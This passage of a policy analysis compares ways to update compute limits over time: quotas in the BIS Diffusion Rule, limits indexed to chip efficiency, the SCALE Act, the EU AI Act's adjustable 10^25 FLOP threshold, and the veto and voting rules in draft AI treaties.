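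The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), set each country's quota at 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 to 2027, with no increase during those years. BIS would approve licences by default until the chips it had licensed since the start of 2025 reached that total, and then deny them. A country whose government gave the United States security assurances could get up to twice as much.

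Companies that met strict security standards could apply for a separate quota in each country where they wanted to build, and these quotas did rise on a timetable:

| Period | Company quota per country (million TPP) | In H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
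| 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

The quota rose eightfold in two years, growing by 20,000 H100-equivalents a quarter until early 2026 and by 50,000 a quarter after that. Each quarter's quota was a running total, so a company could not add it to the next quarter's.

These quotas were set in TPP, so better chips could not loosen them. BIS therefore did not have to forecast efficiency, but it did have to forecast how much computing power would still look safe in 2027. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) presents the three-year plan as a way to give industry predictability, and explains that BIS set no quotas for later years because security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry were all changing.

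The think tank CSIS warned that the fixed country quota might shrink in effect as hardware improved, according to the market-research firm TrendForce. A megawatt limit would never draw this complaint. A quota of 790 million TPP is about 50,000 H100s but only 22,000 B200s. The computing power is the same either way, but the country falls behind as the frontier keeps growing.

The country quotas were also weaker than they looked, because a company's own quota did not count against the country's. Several approved companies could each have installed 320,000 H100-equivalents in a country with a quota of 50,000.

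Analysts disagreed about how many chips the quota allowed. The usual reading is 50,000 H100s, but *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, puts the figure at about 25,000 because it counts the speed-up from skipping zeros. It also cites a magazine article that converted the quota into 50,000 A100s, although an A100 has about a third of an H100's TPP. The usual reading is correct because the TPP formula counts only non-sparse operations, but a treaty limit that experts interpreted this differently would soon lead to disputes.

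The predictability lasted four months. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It said in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements would have been stifling. A treaty schedule would be harder to drop than a regulation, but it too would last only as long as the governments behind it supported it.

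Scheduling limits in megawatts is harder than scheduling the Montreal Protocol's phase-out of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A tonne of a given chemical does the same damage in any year, but a megawatt will support more computation as chips improve, so negotiators have to predict how much more.

### Dividing the limit by an index

An indexed limit replaces the forecast with a measurement:

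limit this year = original limit × (index at signing ÷ index this year)

If computing power per megawatt doubles, the limit halves. This formula avoids errors from assuming the wrong growth rate, but all the difficulty then lies in defining the index. The next table applies the formula to the 10 MW limit, using the gain in rated performance per watt from NVIDIA's H100 of 2022 to its B300 of 2025. Every row compares the same two chips.

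| What the index counts | Gain per watt, H100 to B300 | The 10 MW limit becomes |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 in ordinary cores | 0.76× | 13.2 MW |
| FP16 | 1.4–1.6× | 6.2–6.9 MW |
| TPP | 2.3× | 4.4 MW |
| Shortest format each chip supports | 4.5× | 2.2 MW |

Indexing the limit to FP32 speed would have raised it during three years in which AI chips got much better. A treaty therefore has to specify the number format used in the index and what happens when developers adopt a shorter one.

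The formula also has to specify which chips count. A treaty meant to prevent a race should probably base its limit on the newest chips rather than the average of those installed, even if owners of older chips object.

The dates used to calculate the index matter almost as much. Suppose the parties calculate it each December from chips on sale the previous January and apply it to the following year. The limit then trails the hardware by at least a year. If hardware improves 40% a year, a one-year delay allows the site 14,000 H100-equivalents where the drafters intended 10,000, and a two-year delay allows 19,600.

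A new chip generation makes the index jump. The 80% gain from the A100 to the H100 would have cut the limit by 44% in one step. Drafters could cap the yearly cut at, say, 30% to spread that reduction over two years, but the site would then exceed its intended computing power in the first year.

Manufacturers' specifications are an easy source of data, but the manufacturers themselves set them. A company that raised its chip's rated power by 10% would lower its score by 9%. It could also delay a launch until after the cut-off date, or sell a chip at reduced speed and unlock the rest later. Some makers publish very little. Google, which designs chips mostly for its own data centres, has not published the rated power of its TPU v6e. A state that built chips for a secret programme would have no reason to publish anything, so an index of announced chips would miss the hardware that most worried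 the other side.

If an index is built from declared inventories, old chips lower the average, so a government that kept obsolete hardware plugged in, or just listed it in its inventory, would slow the cut for everyone.

An independent publisher such as Epoch AI would be harder for a party to influence, but publishers revise their methods for good reasons. If a treaty had used Epoch AI's published growth rate, its limit would have changed between the 2023 and 2024 estimates even though the hardware had not changed. A treaty should fix the method at signing and state whether a later correction applies to past years.

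The formula also needs a fallback for years when nobody publishes the index. Without one, a party could freeze the limit by refusing to approve the data. The simplest fallback is a scheduled cut somewhat faster than expected hardware progress, so that a party that refuses the data would probably face a tighter limit than the index would have set.

### Pegging the limit to something that moves

The clearest proposal for a rolling threshold is an American export bill, the *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act*, or SCALE Act. John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, introduced it in April 2026. Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary would reset the maximum performance of AI chips sold to China and other countries of concern every year. The maximum could be no higher than 110% of the performance of the best chip that China makes at scale.

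A chip counts as made "at scale" if a Chinese company designed it, a factory in China makes it in sustained serial production, and output is enough to meet at least 25% of yearly demand for AI hardware among buyers in countries of concern. Prototypes do not count. If no chip qualifies, officials would deny every application.

Huawei's Ascend 910C has a reported TPP of 12,800. If Huawei made enough of them, the SCALE Act's limit could be as high as 14,080 TPP, and NVIDIA could not sell China the H200, which has a TPP of 15,832. For the Act to allow H200 sales, a Chinese company would have to mass-produce a chip of about 14,400 TPP. The January 2026 BIS rule, by contrast, allows case-by-case review of chips up to 21,000 TPP.

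The Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026) calls this a "rolling technical threshold" that lets American companies compete where it is safe without helping China do what it could not do alone. The threshold would probably rise more slowly than the frontier. Feith (2026) testified to the Senate Banking Committee in June that China's best AI chips were much less capable than America's and falling further behind.

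The bill also limits quantity. By default, officials would deny a licence if it pushed the AI hardware that countries of concern hold or can access remotely above 5% of the hardware in the United States. The count includes chips that China makes itself, so if Huawei became more productive, American companies could sell better chips but would have less room under the 5% limit.

The bill's rules for changing the limit favor loosening it. The maximum may not fall below the previous year's unless the Secretary tells Congress in writing that a specific threat requires it. That fits a threshold tied to a competitor's progress, but it could conflict with another rule. If output of the reference chip fell below 25% of demand, the bill would require officials to deny every application and also forbid them to lower the limit, and it does not specify which rule takes precedence. After two years the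 Secretary could change the metrics, which must at first include processing power, memory and links between chips, but either of two congressional committees could block the change.

AIP's *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* (2026) lists no cosponsors and no action after the bill's introduction, and the bill tracker PolicySoup still showed it in committee in August.

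The January 2026 rule instead limits sales of a chip to China to a share of its US sales, so the limit changes as US sales do. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), licensing officials must also refuse Chinese orders that they judge would divert chips from American customers. The SCALE Act would similarly cap the total TPP of a chip exported to countries of concern at 50% of the TPP of the same chip shipped to American users.

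The bill does not say what period that count covers. If officials compared one year's exports with the same year's American sales, the allowance for H200s would fall to almost nothing as American buyers moved on to newer chips. But if they counted every H200 sold since 2024, exporters would have a large allowance for years.

The Diffusion rule also limited the share of a company's AI computing power that could be placed abroad. Approved companies from the United States and its close partners could place no more than 25% outside that group and no more than 7% in any one country outside it, and American companies had to keep at least half in the United States. Since the computing power abroad and the company's total are both measured in TPP, hardware progress cancels out. But a company that doubled its computing power at home could then double it abroad.

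### A threshold relative to the largest model

Lawmakers could define a regulated model in the same relative way, much as the Diffusion rule did. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the rule controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a closed model's developer keeps them private.) The rule's text exempted any model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best openly published model, so the threshold could rise whenever someone published a better open model.

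That design makes sense because guarding a secret model is of little use if anyone can download an equally capable one. But officials had to make a difficult judgement about how much computation a developer would need to reach a given score on an average of common benchmarks. The rule let companies ask BIS for a ruling.

A simpler version would regulate every model trained with more than a tenth of the computation in the largest run so far. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would start at 5 × 10^25. At the 4.5-fold yearly growth that Al Ramiah and colleagues report for leading models, the threshold would take two years to pass 10^27 FLOP, the level at which Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* would stop training altogether.

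A relative threshold can separate large developers from small ones for reporting purposes, without burdening universities as computation gets cheaper. It cannot cap the leading developer, because that developer's own runs determine the threshold, and faster racing would raise it faster. Developers also don't always disclose the size of their runs, so a government would need the right to ask for this information.

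### The same site under each design

The 10 MW site shows how different the aims are. Suppose a treaty fixed the site's share of the world's AI computing power. The site's 10,000 H100-equivalents are 0.07% of a world total of about 15 million. If that total grew 2.5-fold a year, as sales have, the site could hold almost a million H100-equivalents after five years.

| Design | Limit in year 5 | H100-equivalents allowed in year 5 |
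|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 10 MW | 53,800 |
| Schedule assuming 25% growth | 3.3 MW | 17,600 |
| Schedule assuming 40% growth | 1.9 MW | 10,000 |
| Index applied a year late | 2.6 MW | 14,000 |
| Fixed share of the world's stock | about 180 MW | about 980,000 |

A rolling threshold rises with a reference such as the total stock of chips or the size of the largest training run, so it keeps the parties' relative positions the same while the whole field speeds up. That suits an export control meant to preserve a lead, but not an agreement meant to limit computation. It could work for such an agreement only if the reference could not grow faster than the drafters intended, and both the total stock and the largest run can.

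The choice between a schedule and an index is mostly a trade-off between ease of planning and accuracy. A data centre builder wants to know the limit for the life of the building, and a schedule provides this on the day the agreement is signed. With an index, the builder knows next year's limit and has to guess the rest. But if the forecast behind a schedule is wrong, one side bears the whole burden and has a permanent grievance, whereas an index leads to smaller arguments every year.

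Scheduled cuts and formulas work well together. A treaty could cut the limit by 29% a year by default, which would offset a 40% annual rise in efficiency, and the parties could correct it against an index every second year. If efficiency instead rose 55% a year, a site would exceed its intended computing power by at most 23% before the correction, compared with 66% after five uncorrected years. If the parties could not agree on the index, the default cuts would continue, so neither party could loosen the limit by blocking the data.

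### What happens to existing sites when the limit falls

This question has not come up under any of the export rules, because the Diffusion quotas rose or stayed level and officials enforced the country quotas by refusing new licences. A falling megawatt limit, however, applies to buildings that already exist.

An owner with 10,000 H100s and no plans to replace them would have to get down to 7.1 MW after a year, which would mean switching off about 2,900 chips. By year five the site could run about 1,900 of them, or 19% of its original computing power. To stay at 10,000 H100-equivalents, owners would have to keep replacing their hardware with the newest generation, which chipmakers would welcome but poorer parties would not. Owners could lose less computing power by running every chip at lower power instead of switching some off, since this usually reduces a chip's speed by a smaller percentage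 than its power.

The obvious concession is to let existing sites keep their 10 MW allowance. This is harmless while the chips stay the same, because an H100's performance doesn't improve with age. But if owners can install new chips under the old allowance, a site's computing power could still rise the full 5.4-fold over five years. The exemption should therefore cover specific chips rather than the whole site. Inspectors would record the exempt chips, and when an owner retired one, its share of the power allowance would lapse.

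The Diffusion rule offers a partial model. Chips that a country had received before 2025 did not count against its quota, and a company's lost, broken or resold chips dropped out of its total, so it could replace them. Replacement was safe because the quota was in total processing performance (TPP). Under a limit in megawatts, the same rule would be a loophole, because newer chips could do more computing with the same power. A transition period would also loosen the limit. If existing sites got two years to comply, efficiency growth alone would allow them nearly twice the intended computing power by the end.

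A limit in H100-equivalents avoids nearly all of this, because nobody has to remove anything.

### The incentive to build early

Any exemption for existing chips rewards whoever installs the most before the cut-off date, and treaty talks can last for years. Negotiators can address this by setting the cut-off date before the talks start, or at least before the first public draft. BIS did this on a small scale with the Diffusion rule, which came out in mid-January 2025 but counted licensed chips from 1 January, so buyers had no time to react after seeing the text. Buyers who had guessed what was coming still benefited, since their earlier purchases did not count towards the limit.

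The rate at which a scheduled limit falls also affects when developers do their largest runs. If the yearly cut matches hardware progress, an owner gets the same computing power every year and has no reason to hurry or wait. If the cut is too slow, the available computing power grows, and a developer planning a large run does better to wait. If the cut is too fast, a site can do its largest run in the first year, so a treaty intended to slow development would produce a rush at the start. An index causes shorter rushes, because owners who get an efficient new chip first can run more computation than intended until the next update.

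### Parties with less efficient chips

Indexing does not remove the disadvantage that a common megawatt limit gives a country with less efficient chips. Suppose country A starts with 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt and its efficiency improves 40% a year. Country B starts at half that efficiency and improves 15% a year, because export controls deny it the best chips and chipmaking tools. The table shows the effect on one site in each country.

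| Rule | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| At signing, 10 MW each | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 5,000 |
| Year 5, limit indexed to A's chips (1.9 MW) | 10,000 | 1,900 |
| Year 5, limit indexed to B's chips (5.0 MW) | 26,700 | 5,000 |
| Year 5, limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents each | 10,000, using 1.9 MW | 10,000, using 9.9 MW |

If the limit is indexed to A's chips, B's computing power falls by more than 60%, even though B has broken no rule and has improved its hardware. If it is indexed to B's chips, B's computing power stays level and A's nearly triples. The ratio of A's computing power to B's in year five is about 5.3 to 1 either way, because it depends only on the relative efficiency of their chips. The choice of index determines whether the gap widens through B's losses or A's gains, which is enough for the two to fight over it.

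Countries would also dispute which number format to use. Indexing the limit to TPP per watt would most hurt a country with chips without 4-bit hardware, because the limit would drop to reflect an efficiency gain that its chips did not have.

Under a limit in H100-equivalents, B would need about five times as much electricity to match A. China could probably supply that, as Feith counts enormous energy resources among its strengths. A compute limit would therefore let China make up for its weaker chips by using more electricity, while a power limit would constrain a resource it has in abundance. American negotiators would probably prefer a limit in megawatts for the same reason.

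Current American legislation suggests how hard the concession would be. The SCALE Act's policy statement includes preventing any foreign adversary from approaching parity with the United States in AI hardware, and its 5% test would hold China far below parity. A treaty with equal limits in H100-equivalents would give China parity, whereas equal limits in megawatts would keep it behind for as long as its chips were worse.

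## The adjustable threshold in the EU AI Act and similar laws

Schedules and formulas settle in advance how a limit will change. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, instead gives an institution the power to change its threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training computation. The Act's drafters expected better algorithms and hardware to make that threshold out of date. Developers of models above it have extra duties, but the Act doesn't ban the models.

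### What happens above 10^25 FLOP

The threshold applies to general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The Act reserves its strictest duties for models with "systemic risk". A model falls into that class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Regulators cannot easily test for this, so they use computation as a stand-in. Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as having high impact capabilities unless its developer shows otherwise.

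The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control among these risks.

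The threshold can misclassify models in either direction, and the Act provides a way to address each error. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a developer whose model is above the threshold may argue that it "exceptionally does not present systemic risks". The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as how many people use it and which tools it can operate.

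The count is cumulative and covers "activities and methods intended to enhance model capabilities prior to deployment". There are two ways to estimate it, according to Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an outside study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. One is the familiar product of chips, speed, utilisation and time. The other uses the model's design:

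training computation ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15.6 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads. These figures give 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Meta used 16,384 H100s, which would pass the EU threshold in about two weeks at 50% utilisation.

### How the Commission can change the number

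Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art, in light of developments such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency.

Better algorithms and better hardware are reasons to move the threshold in opposite directions. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computation, which is an argument for lowering the threshold. Better hardware doesn't change what 10^25 operations can achieve, but it makes them cheaper. More developers then cross the threshold, so it no longer distinguishes the leaders, which is an argument for raising it.

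EU negotiators settled the Act in December 2023. If the computation used to train leading models has grown 4.5-fold a year since then, a threshold that rose at the same rate would be about 9 × 10^26 FLOP in December 2026. If algorithms have improved threefold a year, a threshold lowered to keep covering models with the same capabilities would be about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The two figures differ by a factor of about 2,500.

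The Act's wording favours the higher figure, because "high impact" means as capable as the most advanced models at the time. The European Commission's Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), supports this reading. It says updates are meant to ensure the threshold still singles out the most advanced models, and that the Commission could change the value or add thresholds.

The Commission makes the change through a delegated act, a measure that amends details of an EU law without reopening the rest of it. The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the steps:

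1. The Commission consults experts chosen by each member state.
2. It adopts the act and immediately notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments.
3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three.
4. The act enters into force if neither objects. It can do so earlier if both announce that they will not object.

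Parliament and the Council can reject a delegated act but cannot rewrite it. Under the EU's founding treaties, an objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments, so, unlike at Wassenaar, one government cannot block a change on its own.

The Commission holds the power to adjust the threshold for five years from 1 August 2024. The term renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before it ends. Either institution can also withdraw the power at any time, but changes already in force stay valid.

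A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports enforcement, but it has no formal part in this procedure. Under Article 51, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a particular model, which the Commission may then designate. The Commission is also free to ask the panel about the threshold. The panel first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

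### The case for 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They think the current level catches too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They also think a compute threshold works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny. Tracking a fixed level of capability would be much harder, because nobody can cheaply measure how fast algorithms improve at the largest scales.

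The study gives reasons to move the threshold in both directions. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it. The reasons to raise it are that society may adapt to a given capability, for instance by using AI to defend against it, and that a regulator can properly assess only a limited number of models. The study gives most weight to the regulator's capacity. It would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower figure would cover many old models, and the Commission can already designate a dangerous small model individually.

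The study compares three ways of updating the figure:

| Method | Main advantage | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tie it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its size | Adjusts automatically | Developers cannot plan, may time disclosures to move the threshold, and gain from better algorithms unnoticed |
| Review it at fixed intervals | Allows time for evidence and consultation | Developers can schedule training around the reviews, and a breakthrough may come between them |
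| Have a permanent expert body assess it continuously | Responds quickly and builds up expertise | Needs a capable institution, and a change may surprise developers |

The first method would have set the threshold at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP when the study appeared and at 10^26 about six months later. The recommended figure is therefore roughly what the automatic rule would produce if its threshold had to last until the next review.

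The study's main text leans towards the expert body, while its summary recommends the twice-yearly reviews with input from experts. The two are compatible, but either would be hard to fit into the procedure in Article 97. If the Commission adopted a new figure in January, it would normally take effect between April and July, and by then the next review would be due. Erben and colleagues suggest publishing projected ranges for future thresholds so that developers can plan. They also suggest setting each threshold to allow for the growth expected before the next review, which would be a doubling over six months.

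### Three years at the same number

The Commission has not adopted any of this. Its online copy of Article 51 still listed the threshold as 10^25 FLOP in late November 2026. No adopted act has changed the threshold, and the Commission does not appear to have publicly proposed one that would. Even if it adopted one in December 2026, the usual objection period would run until March 2027, or June if Parliament or the Council extended it.

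The Commission has had plenty of encouragement to change the threshold. The Joint Research Centre (2025) released the study by Erben and colleagues in October 2025, along with five others on general-purpose models. The study does not represent the Commission's position. A month later the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed some of the Act's other rules. The technology lobby group CCIA, whose members include Apple, Amazon and Google, complained that the package missed a chance to raise the "outdated compute threshold" (Euronews, 2025). The amendments took effect in July 2026. They gave the Commission two new powers to adopt delegated acts but did not change the 10^25 figure.

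In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments, like companies, had urged an update to the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to one. He expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

It is hard to say how many models have already crossed the threshold. A forecast by Erben and colleagues, based on Epoch AI's data, ranges from 25 to 2,007 models for dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reports secondhand that Epoch's count had passed 30 by May 2026, but labels its own evidence weak. If that count is right, the number was near the bottom of the forecast but still above the 10 to 20 that the study wants regulators to watch.

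The regulator's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one person per model if the unit had to evaluate thirty models, and too few to evaluate a few hundred thoroughly.

Pinsent Masons reads Article 51(3) as a statutory duty to update the threshold. But the duty has no deadline and applies only "when necessary", which the Commission decides. There is also a plausible case for waiting, because better algorithms may have made some models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP more dangerous than the leading models of 2023 were. Raising the threshold would end the automatic duties for those models, and the Commission would have to designate the risky ones individually.

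### American laws with a higher number

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, set its reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the figure that Erben and colleagues later recommended for Europe. At 50% utilisation on 16-bit numbers, a developer would need about 23,000 H100s running for 100 days to reach it, ten times as many as the EU threshold requires.

The order also required owners to report clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and whose machines had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. It did not name a number format. The computing threshold equals about 101,000 H100s at FP16, 51,000 H100s at FP8, or 7,100 B300s at FP4. Officials could have argued that 4-bit speed was irrelevant because the order referred to computing capacity for training. But because the format was unspecified, the threshold would still have tightened whenever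 chipmakers sped up shorter number formats and developers learned to train with them.

Both figures were interim. The order required the Commerce Secretary to define the technical conditions and update them regularly, but gave no formula for doing so. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before the department had replaced the interim figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, credits the order with showing that governments can run compute-based reporting, but notes that the reporting's accuracy was never tested against people trying to evade it. The EU and US rules both relied on developers' own figures for training computation.

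California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) towards the total. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties and must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Starting around the beginning of 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", but only the legislature can make the changes.

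| Law | Threshold | Who can change it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP per model | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP per model; 10^20 FLOP/s per cluster | The Commerce Secretary | Revoked in January 2025 |
| SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP per model | The state legislature, after yearly recommendations | In force since January 2026 |

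California requires officials to review its threshold in a report due on a set date each year. The EU law has no such requirement, but the EU can turn a proposed change into law within months, whereas a Californian recommendation could go unused indefinitely. A treaty would need both a fixed review date and a quick procedure for changing the threshold.

### What a treaty could borrow

The EU's clause is meant to keep its threshold in line with the state of the art, but a treaty cap that followed the same rule could not hold computation down. Suppose a treaty capped training at 10^27 FLOP, as Aguirre proposes, and required its parties to keep the cap in line with the state of the art. At 4.5-fold yearly growth, the cap would reach 2 × 10^28 after two years and nearly 2 × 10^30 after five. If every country obeyed the cap, no run would exceed it, so the state of the art would give no reason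 to raise it. The pressure to raise it would come from larger runs by countries outside the treaty or by parties that cheated.

Delays in updating the EU threshold make it stricter, as they did with the older export controls, and create extra work for developers and officials. A vague duty to act "when necessary" is therefore much less of a problem for the EU than it would be for a treaty with a megawatt limit, which becomes looser the longer it goes without an update.

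A treaty could still copy the idea of amending one number by a short procedure, for stated reasons. The stated aim would have to be keeping a quantity fixed, such as the 10,000 H100-equivalents that a 10 MW site limit was meant to allow. More efficient hardware would then be a reason to lower the megawatt limit, whereas in the EU it is mainly a reason to raise the FLOP threshold.

Letting changes take effect unless someone objects would also help, but less so between two rivals. In the EU, blocking a change takes a majority in Parliament or broad support among governments. In a treaty between the United States and China, either country could block a change alone. Negotiators could limit this power by letting a tighter limit take effect unless both countries objected, while requiring both to approve a looser one. Each government could then impose tighter limits on the other, so they would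 probably accept such a rule only for changes within a narrow range, such as cuts that match a measured gain in efficiency.

The five-year term on the Commission's power to revise the threshold is riskier to copy in a treaty. If Parliament withdrew that power, the current EU threshold would stay in force and developers would keep reporting. A treaty's megawatt limit would also stay at its last figure if the parties withdrew the power to revise it, but it would allow more computing as chips became more efficient. A treaty in which this power can expire or be revoked would need scheduled cuts that continue without it.

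An AI agreement could usefully copy the Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold. For example, inspectors could bring an 8 MW site under a 10 MW rule if they found it full of the newest chips. The developer's right to argue for an exemption is harder to copy, because a mistaken exemption under a ban would allow a prohibited training run, whereas in Europe it means that a risky model escapes some evaluations and reports.

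A ban also needs more accurate estimates of training computation than a reporting rule does. Erben and colleagues would treat a developer's two estimates as evidence of non-compliance if they differed more than tenfold, and they note that the two methods normally agree to within a factor of two. A tenfold tolerance may be enough to decide who must file a report, but under the MIRI draft's ban at 10^24 FLOP, a run of nearly 10^25 FLOP could go undetected.

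The timing of notification may be the most transferable detail. Developers have to reserve computing power before a large run, so they know roughly how big it will be. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify regulators once they have committed the resources, and submit the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation and the planned duration. Inspectors could use these to calculate the run's total computation and check it against a cap before the run started.

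## Bodies with power to change a treaty limit

A schedule or a formula corrects a limit only for the changes its drafters foresaw. If developers start training on 4-bit numbers, or a chipmaker stops publishing power ratings, someone has to decide how the limit should change. Governments ordinarily change a treaty by negotiating an amendment and then ratifying it, often through their parliaments. Scher and colleagues note that states have never amended the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or formally amended the Outer Space Treaty. If ratification took three years and chip efficiency grew 40% a year, a megawatt limit would allow 2.7 times the intended computing power by the time the amendment took effect.

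Drafters can avoid this by putting the numbers under a lighter procedure than the rest of the text, as the EU does with the Commission's delegated acts. The Chemical Weapons Convention also separates amendments from technical changes, which need less approval. A procedure of this kind has to settle:

- who may propose a change, and on what evidence
- who decides, and by what majority
- how soon a change takes effect
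- whether tightening and loosening follow the same rule
- which number applies while the parties disagree

### The MIRI draft: a technical body and two vetoes

Scher and colleagues propose two institutions. The Coalition Technical Body, an expert agency, would track chips, check how owners use them and propose changes to technical definitions. The Executive Council, a political body, would start with two members, the United States and China, and could admit others. It would appoint the technical body's head, the Director-General, for a four-year term, renewable once. Decisions the Council initiates would need consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions.

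When waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General may act alone to change the FLOP thresholds for training, the size of the chip clusters that owners may keep unmonitored, and the boundaries of restricted research. A change takes effect immediately and lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The Director-General could, for example, cut the unmonitored allowance from 16 H100-equivalents to 8.

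Tests on new models would provide part of the evidence for changing a limit. The draft allows supervised training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and the technical body could evaluate the resulting models to learn what a given amount of computation can now achieve.

The draft is unclear about ordinary, non-urgent changes. One article has the technical body "propose" them, which suggests that nothing happens until both governments approve. Another allows the body to make the changes itself, subject to the Council's veto, which suggests that a change stands until a government objects. If a government is slow to respond, the change would be on hold under the first reading and in force under the second.

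The draft sets its limits in FLOP and H100-equivalents, so better chips do not loosen them. It also restricts research into more efficient AI chips, partly because a data centre that used them would be easier to hide. If that restriction worked, it would slow the hardware improvements that weaken power and chip-count limits. A treaty that limited megawatts and left chipmakers free to improve their products would depend much more on its procedure for revising the limit.

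### A dispute over a doubling of efficiency

Suppose negotiators add a limit of 10 MW per site to the draft and let the Director-General change it under the urgent procedure. At signing, 10 MW powers 10,000 H100-equivalents. Two years later, country A's best chips are twice as efficient, so 10 MW powers 20,000. The technical body proposes a limit of 5 MW, and country A refuses.

1. The proposal fails, because either Council member can veto it.
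2. The Director-General declares the matter urgent and imposes 5 MW. A's largest sites have to switch off about half their chips.
3. On day 30 the Council considers the cut. It needs consensus, A refuses again, and the limit returns to 10 MW.
4. Country B files a complaint. A has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. B can then take the matter to the Council, where A can block any decision. A has broken no rule in any case.
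5. Three years after the treaty took effect, the Council holds the first of its regular review conferences. By then 10 MW runs about 27,000 H100-equivalents. The conference can discuss the limit, but only the Council can amend the treaty, and it needs A's consent.

The old limit stays in force throughout, except for at most thirty days. Those thirty days are uncertain, because the drafters' notes say that any Council member can veto the technical body's decisions. If that includes urgent decisions, A could veto the cut on the day it began. If it does not, nothing in the draft stops the Director-General from imposing the same cut again on day 31, and A could not dismiss the Director-General without B's agreement.

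B may not push very hard for the cut, because it would hurt B too. Suppose B's chips ran 500 H100-equivalents per megawatt at signing and have improved 15% a year. With 10 MW, B now runs about 6,600 H100-equivalents to A's 20,000. With 5 MW, B would run 3,300 to A's 10,000. The cut would halve A's lead, but it would leave B with a third less computing power than the 5,000 H100-equivalents it had at signing.

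B could also leave the agreement, but it would have to give twelve months' notice and either hand over its chip clusters or disable them under supervision. If B then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining parties could use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. A therefore has little reason to fear that B will leave over the megawatt limit.

Scher and colleagues defend the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the thresholds. That works for a limit in H100-equivalents. But a megawatt limit allows more computing power as chips become more efficient, and the same rule lets a single government block any reduction to it.

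### Fifteen votes, or no voting rule

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a larger council and no vetoes. The council's fifteen members would be the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten states elected for two-year terms. The Director-General has the same thirty-day power. If the council does not reach consensus on a change within 24 hours, a simple majority of members present and voting decides.

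The refusal that blocked the cut to 5 MW would not block it here. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to keep the lower limit. Those six could outvote the United States and China together, and neither government seems likely to accept that for its most important technology. The version by Scher and colleagues keeps the council small so that fewer governments can hold up a change, and because the agreement could not work without the two leading AI powers.

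The two versions also differ on whether a lack of response counts as approval. Under the If Anyone Builds It version, a supervised training run may go ahead if the agency has not responded within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline. The other version requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors before the run starts. An amendment to the website's treaty passes if the council recommends it and no party rejects it within 90 days.

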